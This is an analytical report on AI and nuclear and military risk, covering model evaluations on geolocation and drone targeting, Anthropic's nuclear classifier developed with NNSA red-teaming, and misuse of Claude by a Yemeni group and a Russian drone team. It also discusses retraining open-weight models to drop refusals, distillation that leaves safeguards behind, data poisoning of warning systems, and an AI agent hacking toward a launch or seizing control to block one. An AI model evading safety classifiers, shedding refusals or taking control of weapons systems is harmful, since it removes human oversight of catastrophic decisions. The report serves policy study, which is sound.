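The human figure comes from GeoGuessr, an online game where players guess locations from street-level images. The two Mythos models had a much smaller error than players in the top 0.01%, but the comparison is approximate because the players saw different pictures and could look around the scene. All the models did about equally well on the posts. Even the weakest did far better than always guessing New York, which gave a median error of 727 kilometres. These results suggest that the skill is now common.

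Speed may matter as much as accuracy. In another test, models had to work out which invented social media accounts belonged to the same person. A typical case contained about 37,000 words, which would take a human analyst about two and a half hours just to read. Mythos Preview finished the whole assessment in about 11 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the invented posts were not fully realistic.

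The drone scores fell quickly as the task became harder. No model consistently hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, took evasive action or stood among decoys. In a separate test of dropping a payload, even Sonnet 5 landed 92% of its flights within five metres of a stationary target. When the target weaved in gusting wind, Opus 5 landed 28% and the others almost none. In a third test, Opus 5 got about a third of its flights within five metres of the destination when the satellite navigation signal dropped out. No model handled the hardest kind of false signal.

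No human engineer attempted the drone tasks, so the scores rank the models against each other but don't show whether a model is better than a competent student, or how much it would help one. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not measure this help directly. It regards the results as a minimum, because real developers would have the internet, human colleagues and more attempts. That is plausible for the software but less clear for a complete weapon, since the simulated camera images were much simpler than real ones and no hardware could fail. The tests also covered only small drones, so they are weak evidence about ballistic missiles.

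### A filter built around secrets

Anthropic built a nuclear classifier with the NNSA. Designing such a filter requires knowing which knowledge is dangerous, and in this field much of that knowledge is secret. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA experts began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, or deliberately trying to make it fail, in April 2024. They worked in a top secret environment, where Anthropic believed no leading AI model had been tested before.

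The NNSA could not show Anthropic everything it knew about nuclear weapons, and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations. So the agency wrote its list of warning signs at a classification level it could share with the company, and Anthropic modelled its invented test prompts on the agency's examples. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300. The NNSA checked the classifier's labels, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the cycle. Anthropic announced the result in August 2025, as Axios reported, and was already running the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic.

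This arrangement protected both sides' secrets, but it means the classifier can look directly only for signs that the NNSA was willing to share. Outside researchers can't judge how good the list of signs is, because it is kept private to stop people from using it to get around the classifier. If the final test used prompts that had guided the adjustments, the scores would be somewhat inflated.

The test was also small. The classifier labeled 96.2% of the prompts correctly, and its only mistakes were harmful prompts that it missed. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, so the true rate of false alarms could still be almost 4%. Even at a rate of 1%, if one nuclear conversation in 10,000 were malicious, the classifier would raise about 100 false alarms for each real case.

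Anthropic also reports evidence from live use. The classifier caught deliberately suspicious prompts from some of Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This shows that the system works outside the original test, but it is weaker evidence that the classifier would catch a patient expert who takes care to sound like a reactor engineer.

Some critics doubt that such a filter has much to protect. The blog Lawyers, Guns & Money (2025) collected chatbot drawings of famous bomb designs, including some that the nuclear historian Alex Wellerstein got from Google's Gemini. Most were garbled, although Wikipedia has generally accurate diagrams. The blog also complained that press coverage of the classifier had not explained what prompts the testers used. The drawings are a poor test of what a model can do, because it can draw badly and still explain or calculate well. The blog's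 objection that a bomb also needs fissile material, which a chatbot cannot supply, is harder to answer.

Other developers differ on how much attention nuclear risk deserves. OpenAI at first tracked it together with chemical and biological risk in its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal rules for dangerous capabilities. It later moved nuclear and radiological risk to a research category, for dangers that could be severe but do not yet meet the criteria for tracking. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European rules, lists nuclear risk among its key categories. The two documents serve different purposes, so they don't necessarily contradict each other.

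Google DeepMind groups nuclear weapons with chemical, biological and radiological ones (CBRN). Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers "information risks" from all four fields, and version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated April 2026, keeps a combined capability level for them. A combined level is simple to administer, but it could hide that a model may help much more with a pathogen than with a nuclear bomb.

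### Why fissile material is the larger barrier

Fissile material is the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that sustains the chain reaction in a nuclear explosion. Very few organisations can make it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) concludes that access to this material, rather than hazardous knowledge, is the "principal bottleneck" for a malicious actor. The Forum, an industry body for AI companies, consulted nuclear security experts in a series of workshops in 2025.

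Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, explain that producing nuclear material takes large facilities or gives off detectable emissions, while a team can assemble the weapon in a small laboratory that may never show up in satellite images. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) therefore concentrates on the material and the plants that handle it. This approach has worked well on the whole, though inspectors largely missed Iraq's secret programme until 1991. It also leaves few chances to catch a group that has already obtained the material.

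Someone trying to steal nuclear material needs different information from someone designing a bomb. The experts the Frontier Model Forum consulted worried most about the theft of weapons-usable material and the sabotage of nuclear plants. They thought AI might help an attacker combine scattered public facts about a plant, plan a raid or deceive the staff. A filter that looks for questions about bomb physics could miss all of this. The Forum suggests that testing and strengthening plant security may do more good than concentrating on the models. This conclusion would mean less work for the Forum's members, but it follows from the claim about material.

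The Forum also found that companies struggle to test for the danger because realistic information about threats is often classified. Without it, they can't easily design a good test or decide what score should worry them. Anthropic got around part of this problem because the NNSA cooperated, but a developer without such a partner would have to guess.

Allison and Herzog think the barrier may not last, because AI models could replace some of the scarce specialists that a weapons programme needs, including those who work on producing the material. They stress tacit knowledge, the know-how that engineers learn on the job and rarely write down. This would not require a model built for bomb-making, because companies already profit from improving their models at mathematics, coding and scientific reasoning.

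They express the contest between hiding and detecting a programme as a simple difference:

*RAI*(*t*) = *P*(*t*) − *D*(*t*)

In the model, *P* is a state's ability to evade detection at time *t*, and *D* is the world's ability to detect it. The relative advantage index is *P* minus *D*, so a negative value means that the detectors are ahead. *P* starts at 20 and *D* at 50, which gives an index of −30. *P* then grows quickly and levels off, while *D* rises in occasional jumps, because governments tend to improve monitoring only after a crisis. If *P* doubled twice before the next jump, it would reach 80 and the index would be +30.

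The researchers chose the starting values, and they present the model as a way to organise thinking, not as a forecast. The model shows that a comfortable lead could disappear between two rounds of reform, but it cannot measure how much AI adds to *P*, which is the point in dispute. Allison and Herzog cite a more optimistic scholar, Montgomery, who argues that states may struggle to absorb new technology into their nuclear programmes, as many did in the past. They reply that general-purpose AI is so common that most states will already have people who know how to use it.

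Their argument is more convincing for states than for terrorists. A government with territory, money and a civilian nuclear industry might lack expertise more than anything else. A small group with an excellent AI adviser would still have no uranium. Critics of the nuclear filter are probably right that it prevents very little in the case of such a group, though it may still be worth running if it barely inconveniences users.

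### Why the argument is weaker for missiles and drones

Small drones have no equivalent of fissile material. Their motors, cameras and circuit boards are ordinary commercial goods, and no international agency inspects the factories as the IAEA inspects nuclear plants. Skilled amateurs can contribute a great deal. Allison and Herzog recall that Ukraine's drone-racing community became the core of its military drone operations. When the parts are easy to buy, software that finds and follows a target makes up a larger share of what a builder still lacks, and language models are good at writing software.

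Ballistic missiles fall in between. They need engines, propellant and test flights, which a chatbot can't provide. But the Yemeni group already had enough hardware to fire a rocket, and it used Claude for help with the guidance. Anthropic expects access to materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important constraint "for now". The failed test is consistent with that view, but one failure is normal in rocket development and does not mean the next attempt will fail.

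The material barrier gives no protection against a state that already has nuclear warheads. Better missile guidance would directly improve that state's arsenal, whether its engineers or an AI model wrote the code.

### Ordinary work and open models

A filter for missile and drone software has to distinguish weapons work from similar-looking civilian work. Eight of the nine accounts that Anthropic linked to the Russian drone team had done only ordinary freelance jobs. The procurement manager's requests for quotes and supplier lists each seemed mundane, and only the overall pattern revealed their purpose. Anthropic has since launched new classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development, which it admits will be imperfect.

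Anthropic draws a stronger conclusion from the biological cases in the same report. It says a classifier can't reliably identify a user's intent when the work is highly technical and has both good and bad uses, so it can't permit the good uses while preventing the bad ones. Anthropic wants to offer its most powerful biology capabilities only to users it has verified. The same reasoning would apply to guidance software, but verification can fail there because an honest drone company may employ someone who does weapons work on the side.

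All of these controls work only if the model runs on the developer's computers. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computers, the developer can't ban their account or read their conversations, and a user with enough skill can retrain the model to stop refusing. The researcher who chose targets in Taiwan had already connected the targeting program to a model on an internal network, and a ban by Anthropic would not switch off that model.

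Open-weight models are still weaker at some of this work. Kimi K3 almost never hit the vehicle in the drone tests, but it landed 83% of its payload flights within five metres of a stationary target and was about as good as Sonnet 5 at identifying where photographs were taken. Anthropic warns that the gap "should not be mistaken for safety". Anthropic has an interest in this warning because it sells closed models that compete with Kimi, but its own test scores support the warning.

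Training on Claude's answers may be closing part of the gap. Anthropic accuses Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi, of collecting Claude's answers to train its own models, and points out that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to models trained this way. The Next Web notes that Beijing has rejected similar claims made in a US intelligence advisory.

A developer that plans to publish a model has to build in any protection beforehand, because it can't recall the copies. The Frontier Model Forum mentions removing dangerous information from a model, but considers it an open question how well filtering the training data works. It also suggests limiting which sensitive facts about nuclear plants are public, which would help no matter which model an attacker used. Neither measure would do much about missile guidance, because a model's skill there comes largely from the general mathematics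 and programming that make it useful.

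## False warnings of a nuclear attack

A nuclear-armed state could launch its weapons because it believes a false warning. Warning systems have raised false alarms since 1960, long before anyone considered adding modern AI. The best-known cases show which kinds of fault cause false alarms and what has kept those alarms from leading to a launch.

### Five false alarms

On 5 October 1960, an early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland mistook the moon rising over Norway for a massive Soviet attack. It reported the attack with 99.9% certainty, according to Wright's *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015). The report put NORAD on maximum alert, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, but staff quickly understood the mistake, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). In a widely repeated account, a senior officer asked where the Soviet leader,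 Nikita Khrushchev, was. He was in New York for a United Nations meeting, which made a Soviet attack on the United States unlikely.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the US bombers and land-based missiles, showed a mass Soviet attack. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live display. Investigators could not reproduce the failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but there was no money for one.

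In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded a memo in which Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Jimmy Carter. The NORAD display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines. Within a minute, officers had noticed that the warning satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars had also detected nothing. Brown wrote that officials had conclusively judged the attack false in under six minutes. By then, ten fighters had taken off, along with the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, without the president on board.

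Accounts of the 1979 alarm conflict. Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear forces. Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, while PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports only that Minuteman missile crews received a preliminary warning. In a later summary, the National Security Archive writes that NORAD concluded an attack was under way eight minutes after the missiles appeared, which is hard to reconcile with the six minutes Brown gave. Brown had access to the full record, but he had an interest in reassuring the president.

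Sources disagree about when the most famous episode happened. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was woken at 3 a.m. and told of 250 missiles, then 2,200. He was a minute away from calling the president when a third call cancelled the warning. The National Security Archive places this in November 1979, but Kimball places it in June 1980. In his memoirs, Robert Gates blames exercise tapes, which fits 1979. The number 2,200 fits June 1980 better, because the fault that month filled displays with 2s.

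That fault was in a 46-cent chip. To check that the lines worked, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip began to replace some of the zeros with 2s. At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at SAC showed two missiles from submarines and, 18 seconds later, 200. SAC phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but SAC still sent its bomber crews to start their engines. A Pentagon screen later showed 220 long-range missiles that had supposedly already landed.

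Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated false missile warnings for the US Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). They found that every command post had rejected the false data within minutes because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. They concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war.

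*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the alerts from declassified records and gives a less reassuring account. NORAD judged the data false at 2:40 a.m., yet nine minutes later the Pentagon's duty officer called a higher-level conference, and a command aircraft in the Pacific took off. The alert lasted 33 minutes. Three days later, the fault returned while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and SAC sent its crews to their bombers again, although the command posts now knew that the display was unreliable. The chip also doesn't explain every false reading. It should have produced only 2s, but on 28 May one display had briefly shown 9,000 missiles. Brown later told Carter that the suspect circuit had not failed again in tests.

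The Soviet Union had a false alarm on 26 September 1983, when its new warning satellites reported one American missile launch and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the warning was false. He doubted that anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and the ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off high clouds, not missile exhaust.

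Nobody can know whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war, though people often credit him with it. He had no authority to launch anything. His job was to judge the warning and report it, so reporting it as genuine would have been only one step toward a launch. His superiors would still have had to convince the political leadership, and the radars would still have shown nothing. But the alarm came at a very bad time, less than four weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) describes a secret US review from 1990, which concluded that the United States may have put relations "on a hair trigger" in 1983. Leaders who already expected an attack might not have waited for the radars.

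In the Norwegian case, on 25 January 1995, the radar worked correctly, so a better one would not have prevented the false alarm. Russian crews saw a large rocket rise off Norway and thought it might be a missile from an American submarine. It was a research rocket for studying the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. A phone call to them might have prevented the alarm. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes, the crews could see that the rocket was flying away from Russia. Some analysts consider this the most dangerous false alarm since the Cold War. Others doubt that Yeltsin seriously considered firing over a single rocket when relations with the West were fairly calm.

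### Why most alarms are false

These five cases are a small selection. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings between January 1979 and June 1980. They counted another 147 about possible threats to North America, or about one every four days. Four went on to a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior officers. None reached the final stage, which brings in the president.

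Two of the four were the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980. The third, in March 1980, followed a real Soviet launch of four missiles from submarines for troop training. The fourth came in October 1979, when a radar mistook an old rocket body falling from orbit for a submarine-launched missile. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, got the call at four in the morning. He said it made him wonder how to use his "remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

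Officials counted false alarms differently. Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, told Carter that there had been seven since 1960, and that NORAD's commander had expressed no confidence in any of them. Brzezinski did not define what he was counting, so Hart and Goldwater's figure of four in 18 months does not necessarily show that alarms had become more frequent.

A good warning system can still produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. Let *p* be the chance of an attack on a given day, *s* the chance that the system detects a real attack, and *f* the chance of a false alarm on a day without one. The chance that an alarm is real is then:

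(*p* × *s*) / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Suppose the chance of an attack is one in a million per day, and a warning system detects 99.9% of attacks but raises a false alarm on one quiet day in 10,000. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the true chance of an attack. A million days, or about 2,700 years, would bring about one real attack and 100 false alarms, so only about 1% of alarms would be real, even though the system almost never misses an attack.

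The table shows the effect of improving the sensor or adding a second one. With two sensors, an alarm counts only if both raise it.

| Arrangement | False alarms per million quiet days | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 100 | About 1% |
| One sensor with ten times fewer false alarms | 10 | About 9% |
| Two original sensors with independent faults | 0.01 | About 99% |
| Two original sensors, where 1% of the first one's false alarms also fool the second | About 1 | About 50% |
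| Two original sensors that share every fault | 100 | About 1% |

Adding a second, independent sensor helps far more than greatly improving the first. Requiring both sensors to agree slightly lowers the share of attacks detected, from 99.9% to 99.8%. But the benefit depends heavily on the sensors being independent. If just one in a hundred false alarms has a cause that triggers both sensors, an alarm that seems 99% likely to be real is only about 50% likely to be real.

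The real warning system did worse than the one in the illustration. There were four threat assessment conferences in 18 months, or about one every 137 days. If the chance of an attack was one in a million per day, the chance that such a conference was about a real attack was roughly one in 7,000. Senior officers therefore had good reason to assume that an alarm was false, but this assumption could delay their response to a real attack. The National Security Archive recounts that Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, was disturbed by what he saw as complacency about false alarms.

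The chance of an attack also changes with politics. If leaders believe it has risen to one in a thousand per day, they should consider an alarm from the same single sensor 91% likely to be real. That conclusion is correct if the danger has risen that much, but leaders who overestimate the danger out of fear will place unjustified trust in a false alarm. This is why the timing of Petrov's alarm matters so much, and why the calm response to the American alarms is weak evidence of what would happen in a severe crisis.

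### What AI could improve

The case for AI in early warning is strong in some respects. Many false alarms begin when something harmless resembles a missile, and machine learning is good at telling similar patterns apart. Hart and Goldwater describe satellites that already compared heat signals with those of earlier Soviet missiles, but had to stay sensitive enough not to miss a launch. A trained model could use many more features of the signal, so it might reduce false alarms without missing more attacks. Engineers can train it on data from many test flights and space launches.

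Agahi argues that AI could also find connections in the data that human analysts would miss in a crisis. It could catch a faulty sensor before anyone mistakes the fault for an attack. Even Shanahan, a retired US general who is worried about AI in nuclear command, accepts in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that better early warning could make nuclear-armed states more secure.

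The most valuable result might be more time for the president to decide. In the earlier illustration of a 15-minute flight, halving the six minutes spent before the decision would give the president six minutes instead of three. AI would probably save less in practice, because a radar can't detect a missile until it rises above the radar's horizon, however fast the software is.

The arithmetic limits what AI can achieve by filtering alone. Even if AI cut false alarms by 90%, ten out of eleven alarms in the illustration would still be false. Commanders would need to remember this after years without an alarm, when a rare one might seem more convincing than it should.

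Simpler measures can also do some of what people want from AI. The changes made after June 1980 required no machine learning and are easy to inspect. NORAD changed the line-check message so that it no longer resembled an attack report, added a program to check that outgoing messages matched the incoming data, and added a display of what it was sending to the other command posts, which it previously could not see. SAC told its duty officer that, under most conditions, he should compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. The GAO, which audits the US government, judged in 1981 that the changes to the messages should prevent a repeat.

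Changes in doctrine might also give a president more time to decide, with less risk than AI, according to experts at a workshop summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). A president who did not plan to fire before the warheads arrived would gain far more time than any software could provide. Some participants feared that faster analysis would encourage faster decisions, which would use up the time it saved.

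### How AI could make false warnings worse

The lack of real attacks to train on matters because a launch is not always an attack. In March 1980, sensors correctly detected the launch of four missiles, and the hard part was deciding what it meant. Agahi similarly argues that this judgment depends on political and military context that an AI system may lack.

Engineers could use simulated attacks as training data, but those would reflect their own ideas about how an enemy would behave. After the false alarm of 1979, Brown told Carter that NORAD's staff could not immediately recognise the attack on their screens as false because it was a realistic test. A model trained on such simulations might have been more likely than the staff to classify the attack as real, since it would have closely matched the training data.

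Unfamiliar conditions are a related problem, and the Federation of American Scientists lists them among AI's known weaknesses. The moon, the sunlit clouds and the unusually large research rocket were new to the people or machines that misread them. Engineers can add each case to the training data afterwards, but the next serious false alarm may well have a cause that nobody has recorded.

The system may also be confident when it is wrong. The Greenland warning was false despite a reported certainty of 99.9%. A model's confidence score usually reflects how strongly an input resembles one category rather than another. If the model was trained only on missiles and aircraft, it can rate the moon as very probably a missile. Engineers can test whether inputs that score 99% are missiles 99% of the time, but only for the kinds of input they have already collected.

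The greatest danger may come from software that merges data from several sensors. If one program cleans, combines and interprets the infrared and radar feeds, an error in it can affect all the evidence at once, even though the sensors rarely make the same mistake. The operators may think they have two confirmations when they have only one. This would move the system from the third row of the table toward the last, even if the program made each sensor more accurate. Shanahan warns that such errors could spread across linked systems, and that decision-makers may not know AI has shaped the information they see.

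Merging can also hide the clues that expose a false alarm. In June 1980, officers became suspicious because the numbers were erratic and the command posts disagreed. A program built to give everyone one consistent picture might have smoothed out the erratic numbers and hidden the disagreement. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* also notes that the officers at SAC could phone NORAD to ask about a strange number, but a phone call won't help much if NORAD does not know how an AI system produced its assessment.

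Experts at the Federation of American Scientists' workshop considered early warning one of the lower-stakes uses, as long as older, rule-based software combined the data. They were more worried about generative AI, which writes text and makes images. That distinction is sensible, but the older software also posed risks. The safer design is to let AI add an assessment while operators keep at least one sensor feed that AI has not processed. Operators could then still check the sensors directly, as officers did in 1979 and 1980, when they found no sign of an attack.

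A false alarm in one country can also set off a real alert that another country detects. After the 1980 alarms, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might detect the American alert and respond with one of their own. An official could not promise that they wouldn't, and said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. If both sides used AI to spot and answer each other's moves more quickly, people would have less time to stop one alert from triggering another.

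### Deliberate deception

The calculation above treats faults as accidents. An attacker can choose a method that fools several sensors together, which makes it harder to guarantee that they fail independently. The attacker might disguise what the sensors observe, alter the data on its way to the command post, or corrupt a model's training data (data poisoning). The Federation of American Scientists also warns that changes to an input too small for a person to notice can make some AI models misclassify it.

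Few attackers would want a nuclear-armed state to believe it is under attack, because a hostile state that caused a false warning might be the target of the retaliation. A terrorist group or a third country might see an advantage in starting a war between two others, but would probably find it much harder to produce matching false evidence in satellites and radars. A state would more plausibly aim to hide a real attack or make its enemy distrust its own sensors. Hart and Goldwater worried about this in 1980, when they asked whether the command posts could have handled a real attack that began with erroneous data.

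Preparing for deception also has a drawback. Operators who learn that an enemy may plant false data have reason to doubt the all-clear as well as the alarm. Similarly, if staff found an intrusion during a crisis, they might mistake it for the first stage of an attack even if the intruder was only spying.

Fabricated media would instead change what leaders expect. Shanahan's examples are fake audio or video of a political or military leader, and false stories that language models tailor to particular audiences. If a fake speech persuaded leaders that the chance of an attack had risen from one in a million to one in a thousand, an ordinary false alarm that would have seemed 1% likely to be real would seem 91% likely. The deceiver would not need to tamper with the warning system, but the false alarm would have to happen at the right moment. A direct line to the other government could help expose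 the fake if leaders trusted the answer.

### Could an AI hack its way to a launch?

It would be very difficult for an AI to break into a US military network and fire missiles by itself, a popular fear familiar from films. Even if it reached networks isolated from the internet, it would face the sealed authenticators, electronic locks and two-person rules that guard a launch. Imitating the president's voice perfectly would not be enough, because the AI would also need the codes on the president's card.

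None of these barriers is perfect. Sensor data, software updates and maintenance staff could all carry something harmful into an isolated network. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop suggested isolation as a way to keep AI agents from spreading between systems, but this depends on a state keeping its systems isolated as it modernises them. The Pentagon's effort to connect sensors and weapons across the services works against this isolation. Still, an intruder would have to defeat several different kinds of barrier, and hacking skill does not help much in getting past a sealed envelope or a second officer.

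The intruder would find it easier to disrupt the system than to launch a weapon. Workshop participants also discussed whether an AI agent might take control and prevent a launch. This could be dangerous too, because a government that feared losing control of its weapons this way might be tempted to use them early in a crisis, or to give more people the authority to fire.

Corrupting the warning would also be easier than forging the order, since none of these barriers stops a genuine order based on false data. Money spent on protecting and separating the warning sensors therefore probably reduces the danger more than money spent on further locks for the weapons. The barriers are also weaker in any state that lets a machine pass on the order to fire, because an intruder would have fewer people to deceive.

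## Nuclear launch without a fresh human decision

A national leader can decide in advance when to launch the state's nuclear weapons, so that retaliation does not depend on the leader surviving an attack. One way is to delegate the decision to officers. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) notes that US presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did this for various circumstances. An officer with this authority judges whether the circumstances have arisen and then decides whether to launch.

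A machine can take over some or all of that work. It may detect the preset conditions and pass launch authority to officers, who can still refuse to fire, or it may detect the conditions and fire on its own. Both count as automated launch because the leader makes no fresh decision.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union built a machine that passed authority to officers. The system, called Perimeter or Dead Hand, entered service in January 1985. Soviet leaders feared that accurate American missiles, fired from submarines close to the coast, could kill them before they ordered a reply. Valery Yarynich, one of Perimeter's developers, later described how it worked:

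1. A senior official switched the system on in a crisis. Otherwise it stayed mostly dormant.
2. Sensors monitored ground tremors, radiation and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil.
3. If the readings indicated an explosion, the system checked whether it still had a link to the General Staff, the military high command.
4. If the link worked and no more signs of attack appeared for some time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shut down, because surviving leaders could give the order themselves.
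5. If the link was dead, the system gave launch authority to the crew of a deep bunker.

According to the journalist David Hoffman, three duty officers in that bunker would have decided whether to launch small command rockets, which would have flown across the country and radioed launch orders to the remaining missiles. The officers could have refused, but they would have had little information besides the sensor readings and the silence from Moscow, so it is unclear how well they could have caught a mistake.

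Former Soviet officials disagreed about how automatic the system was. General Varfolomey Korobushin said in 1992 that it would launch every missile even if all the commanders were dead. General Andrian Danilevich said the same year that the military had considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous. Viktor Surikov, who had helped run a missile research institute, said the high command turned the design down on Korobushin's own advice. Most of these accounts are consistent if engineers designed a fully automatic version, the high command rejected it, and a version with a crew went into service. Hoffman gives this account, and the more recent sources mostly agree.

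Perimeter's trigger was much harder to set off by mistake than a missile warning. The rising moon once caused a false alarm on an American radar, but it could not have produced the ground shaking and radiation that Perimeter checked for. Perimeter also required a loss of contact with the high command. An accidental explosion of a Soviet warhead during a communications failure might still have met both conditions, which is one reason the crew mattered.

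Some people who oppose automated launch would accept delegation once a nuclear war has begun. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on nuclear policy, insists that a human must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons, but he expects leaders to delegate later decisions, perhaps even to AI.

Perimeter probably still exists in some form. Sergey Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, confirmed in 2011 that it was operational. *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) cites an interview in which Viktor Yesin, a retired general from those forces, said it had been improved and still worked. But Yesin warned in 2018 that it might become ineffective after the United States left the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. Both officers knew the system, but they had a reason to make it sound formidable, and nobody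 outside Russia has publicly verified its condition. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) classes Perimeter as a system of hard-coded rules, so its existence is not evidence that Russia trusts modern AI with a launch.

### Why a secret system does not deter

An enemy decides whether to attack based on the retaliation it expects. Former Soviet officials described Perimeter to American interviewers only in the early 1990s. Before then, an American planner who had never heard of the system could not have accounted for it when estimating the chance of Soviet retaliation. The plot of the film *Dr. Strangelove* depends on this problem, because the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine but has not yet announced it when an American bomber attacks.

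Lowther and McGiffin write that after the United States learned of Perimeter, it used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not directly target the Soviet leadership. They give no date or document for this. If they are right, Perimeter influenced American policy only once the Americans knew about it.

A system like Perimeter can calm the leaders who control it even if the enemy doesn't know it exists. Yarynich said that a Soviet leader who received an uncertain warning could switch Perimeter on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if the warning was true and the leader died. That would remove much of the pressure to launch under attack, which is probably the best argument for Perimeter.

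### The case for an American system

Lowther and McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, want the United States to consider a system of its own. They argue that newer weapons leave a president even less time than ballistic missiles do. A hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch, and stealthy cruise missiles might go undetected for most of their flight. A president might not have time to assess the attack and send an order before the warheads destroyed the command system.

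They consider three other remedies. The United States could build forces that are more likely to survive a first strike, for example by putting land-based missiles on roads and railways. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence shows that an attack is imminent. Or it could place its own fast missiles near its adversaries, in the hope that shared danger would lead to arms control. They see drawbacks in all three and in AI, which they say "is no panacea". They call for a new way to deal with shrinking decision time but do not insist on AI.

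They gave more detail five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. A new president would go through possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. During an attack, the system in manual mode would show the president the response chosen for the closest scenario. In automatic mode, it would detect the attack, match it to the closest scenario and authorise the chosen response. The president could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the adversary about the switch.

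A 2019 report by Field, *Strangelove redux*, described the original proposal as giving AI control over the launch button. That description is fair for automatic mode, although the president would have chosen the possible responses. Perimeter required a nuclear explosion and a broken link, and then a crew's consent, whereas the American system would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons, before any had exploded. Automatic mode would also conflict with the US pledge to keep a human in the loop.

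Manual mode would keep much of the benefit. The president would have considered the options calmly in advance and have them ready, but could still notice that the real attack differed from every rehearsed scenario. Automatic mode adds a response when the president is dead, unreachable or too slow.

### Testing the argument

The general argument for letting a machine fire has four premises:

1. A nuclear threat fails if the enemy thinks the leader may back down.
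2. A machine removes the leader's option to back down.
3. The enemy knows about the machine and believes that it will fire.
4. The machine will not fire by mistake.

If all four are true, an attacker can expect certain retaliation, and automation makes deterrence stronger at no risk of an accidental war.

However, a threat can work even when the leader may well back down. The economist Thomas Schelling compared nuclear bargaining to two mountain climbers tied together. A climber's threat to jump is hard to believe, because both would die, but moving closer to the edge raises the chance of a fall, and that may be enough to make the other climber give in. Similarly, if the harm from nuclear retaliation would be a thousand times greater than what an attacker could gain, even a 1% chance of retaliation makes the attack not worth the risk.

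Automation therefore adds least to deterrence of a nuclear attack on the homeland, where deterrence is already strongest. It could add more where leaders have good reason to hesitate, such as in defence of an ally. Charles de Gaulle doubted that the United States would trade New York for Paris. But a machine that launched automatically to defend an ally would commit Americans to a war that their president might rightly want to avoid.

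The risk that a leader is killed before ordering retaliation is different from the risk that a leader hesitates. Submara crews with prearranged instructions can retaliate after a leader's death without an automated launch system, provided that their submarines survive and they can establish what has happened. Lowther and McGiffin object that waiting for the first strike means accepting many American deaths. But launching earlier would not stop missiles already in flight, so it would save those people only if the prospect of an early launch had deterred the attack.

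The claim that a machine removes the option to back down also comes from Schelling's work. In a game of chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. This fails if the other driver doesn't see it or has also thrown out their wheel. Two states with automated launch systems could be like two drivers without steering wheels, with neither leader able to stop a nuclear exchange.

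Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, imagined an extreme version of this idea in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), a computer that would destroy all human life if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States. Such a machine would be frightening and would retaliate automatically. Kahn nonetheless rejected it because nobody could control it, so a fault or a miscalculation could kill everyone.

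A less extreme system has the same difficulty. Nobody can correct a mistake unless the leader can switch the system off, but if the leader can, the enemy may expect that to happen, and the threat is hardly more believable than before. Perimeter's crew made it safer but also made retaliation less certain.

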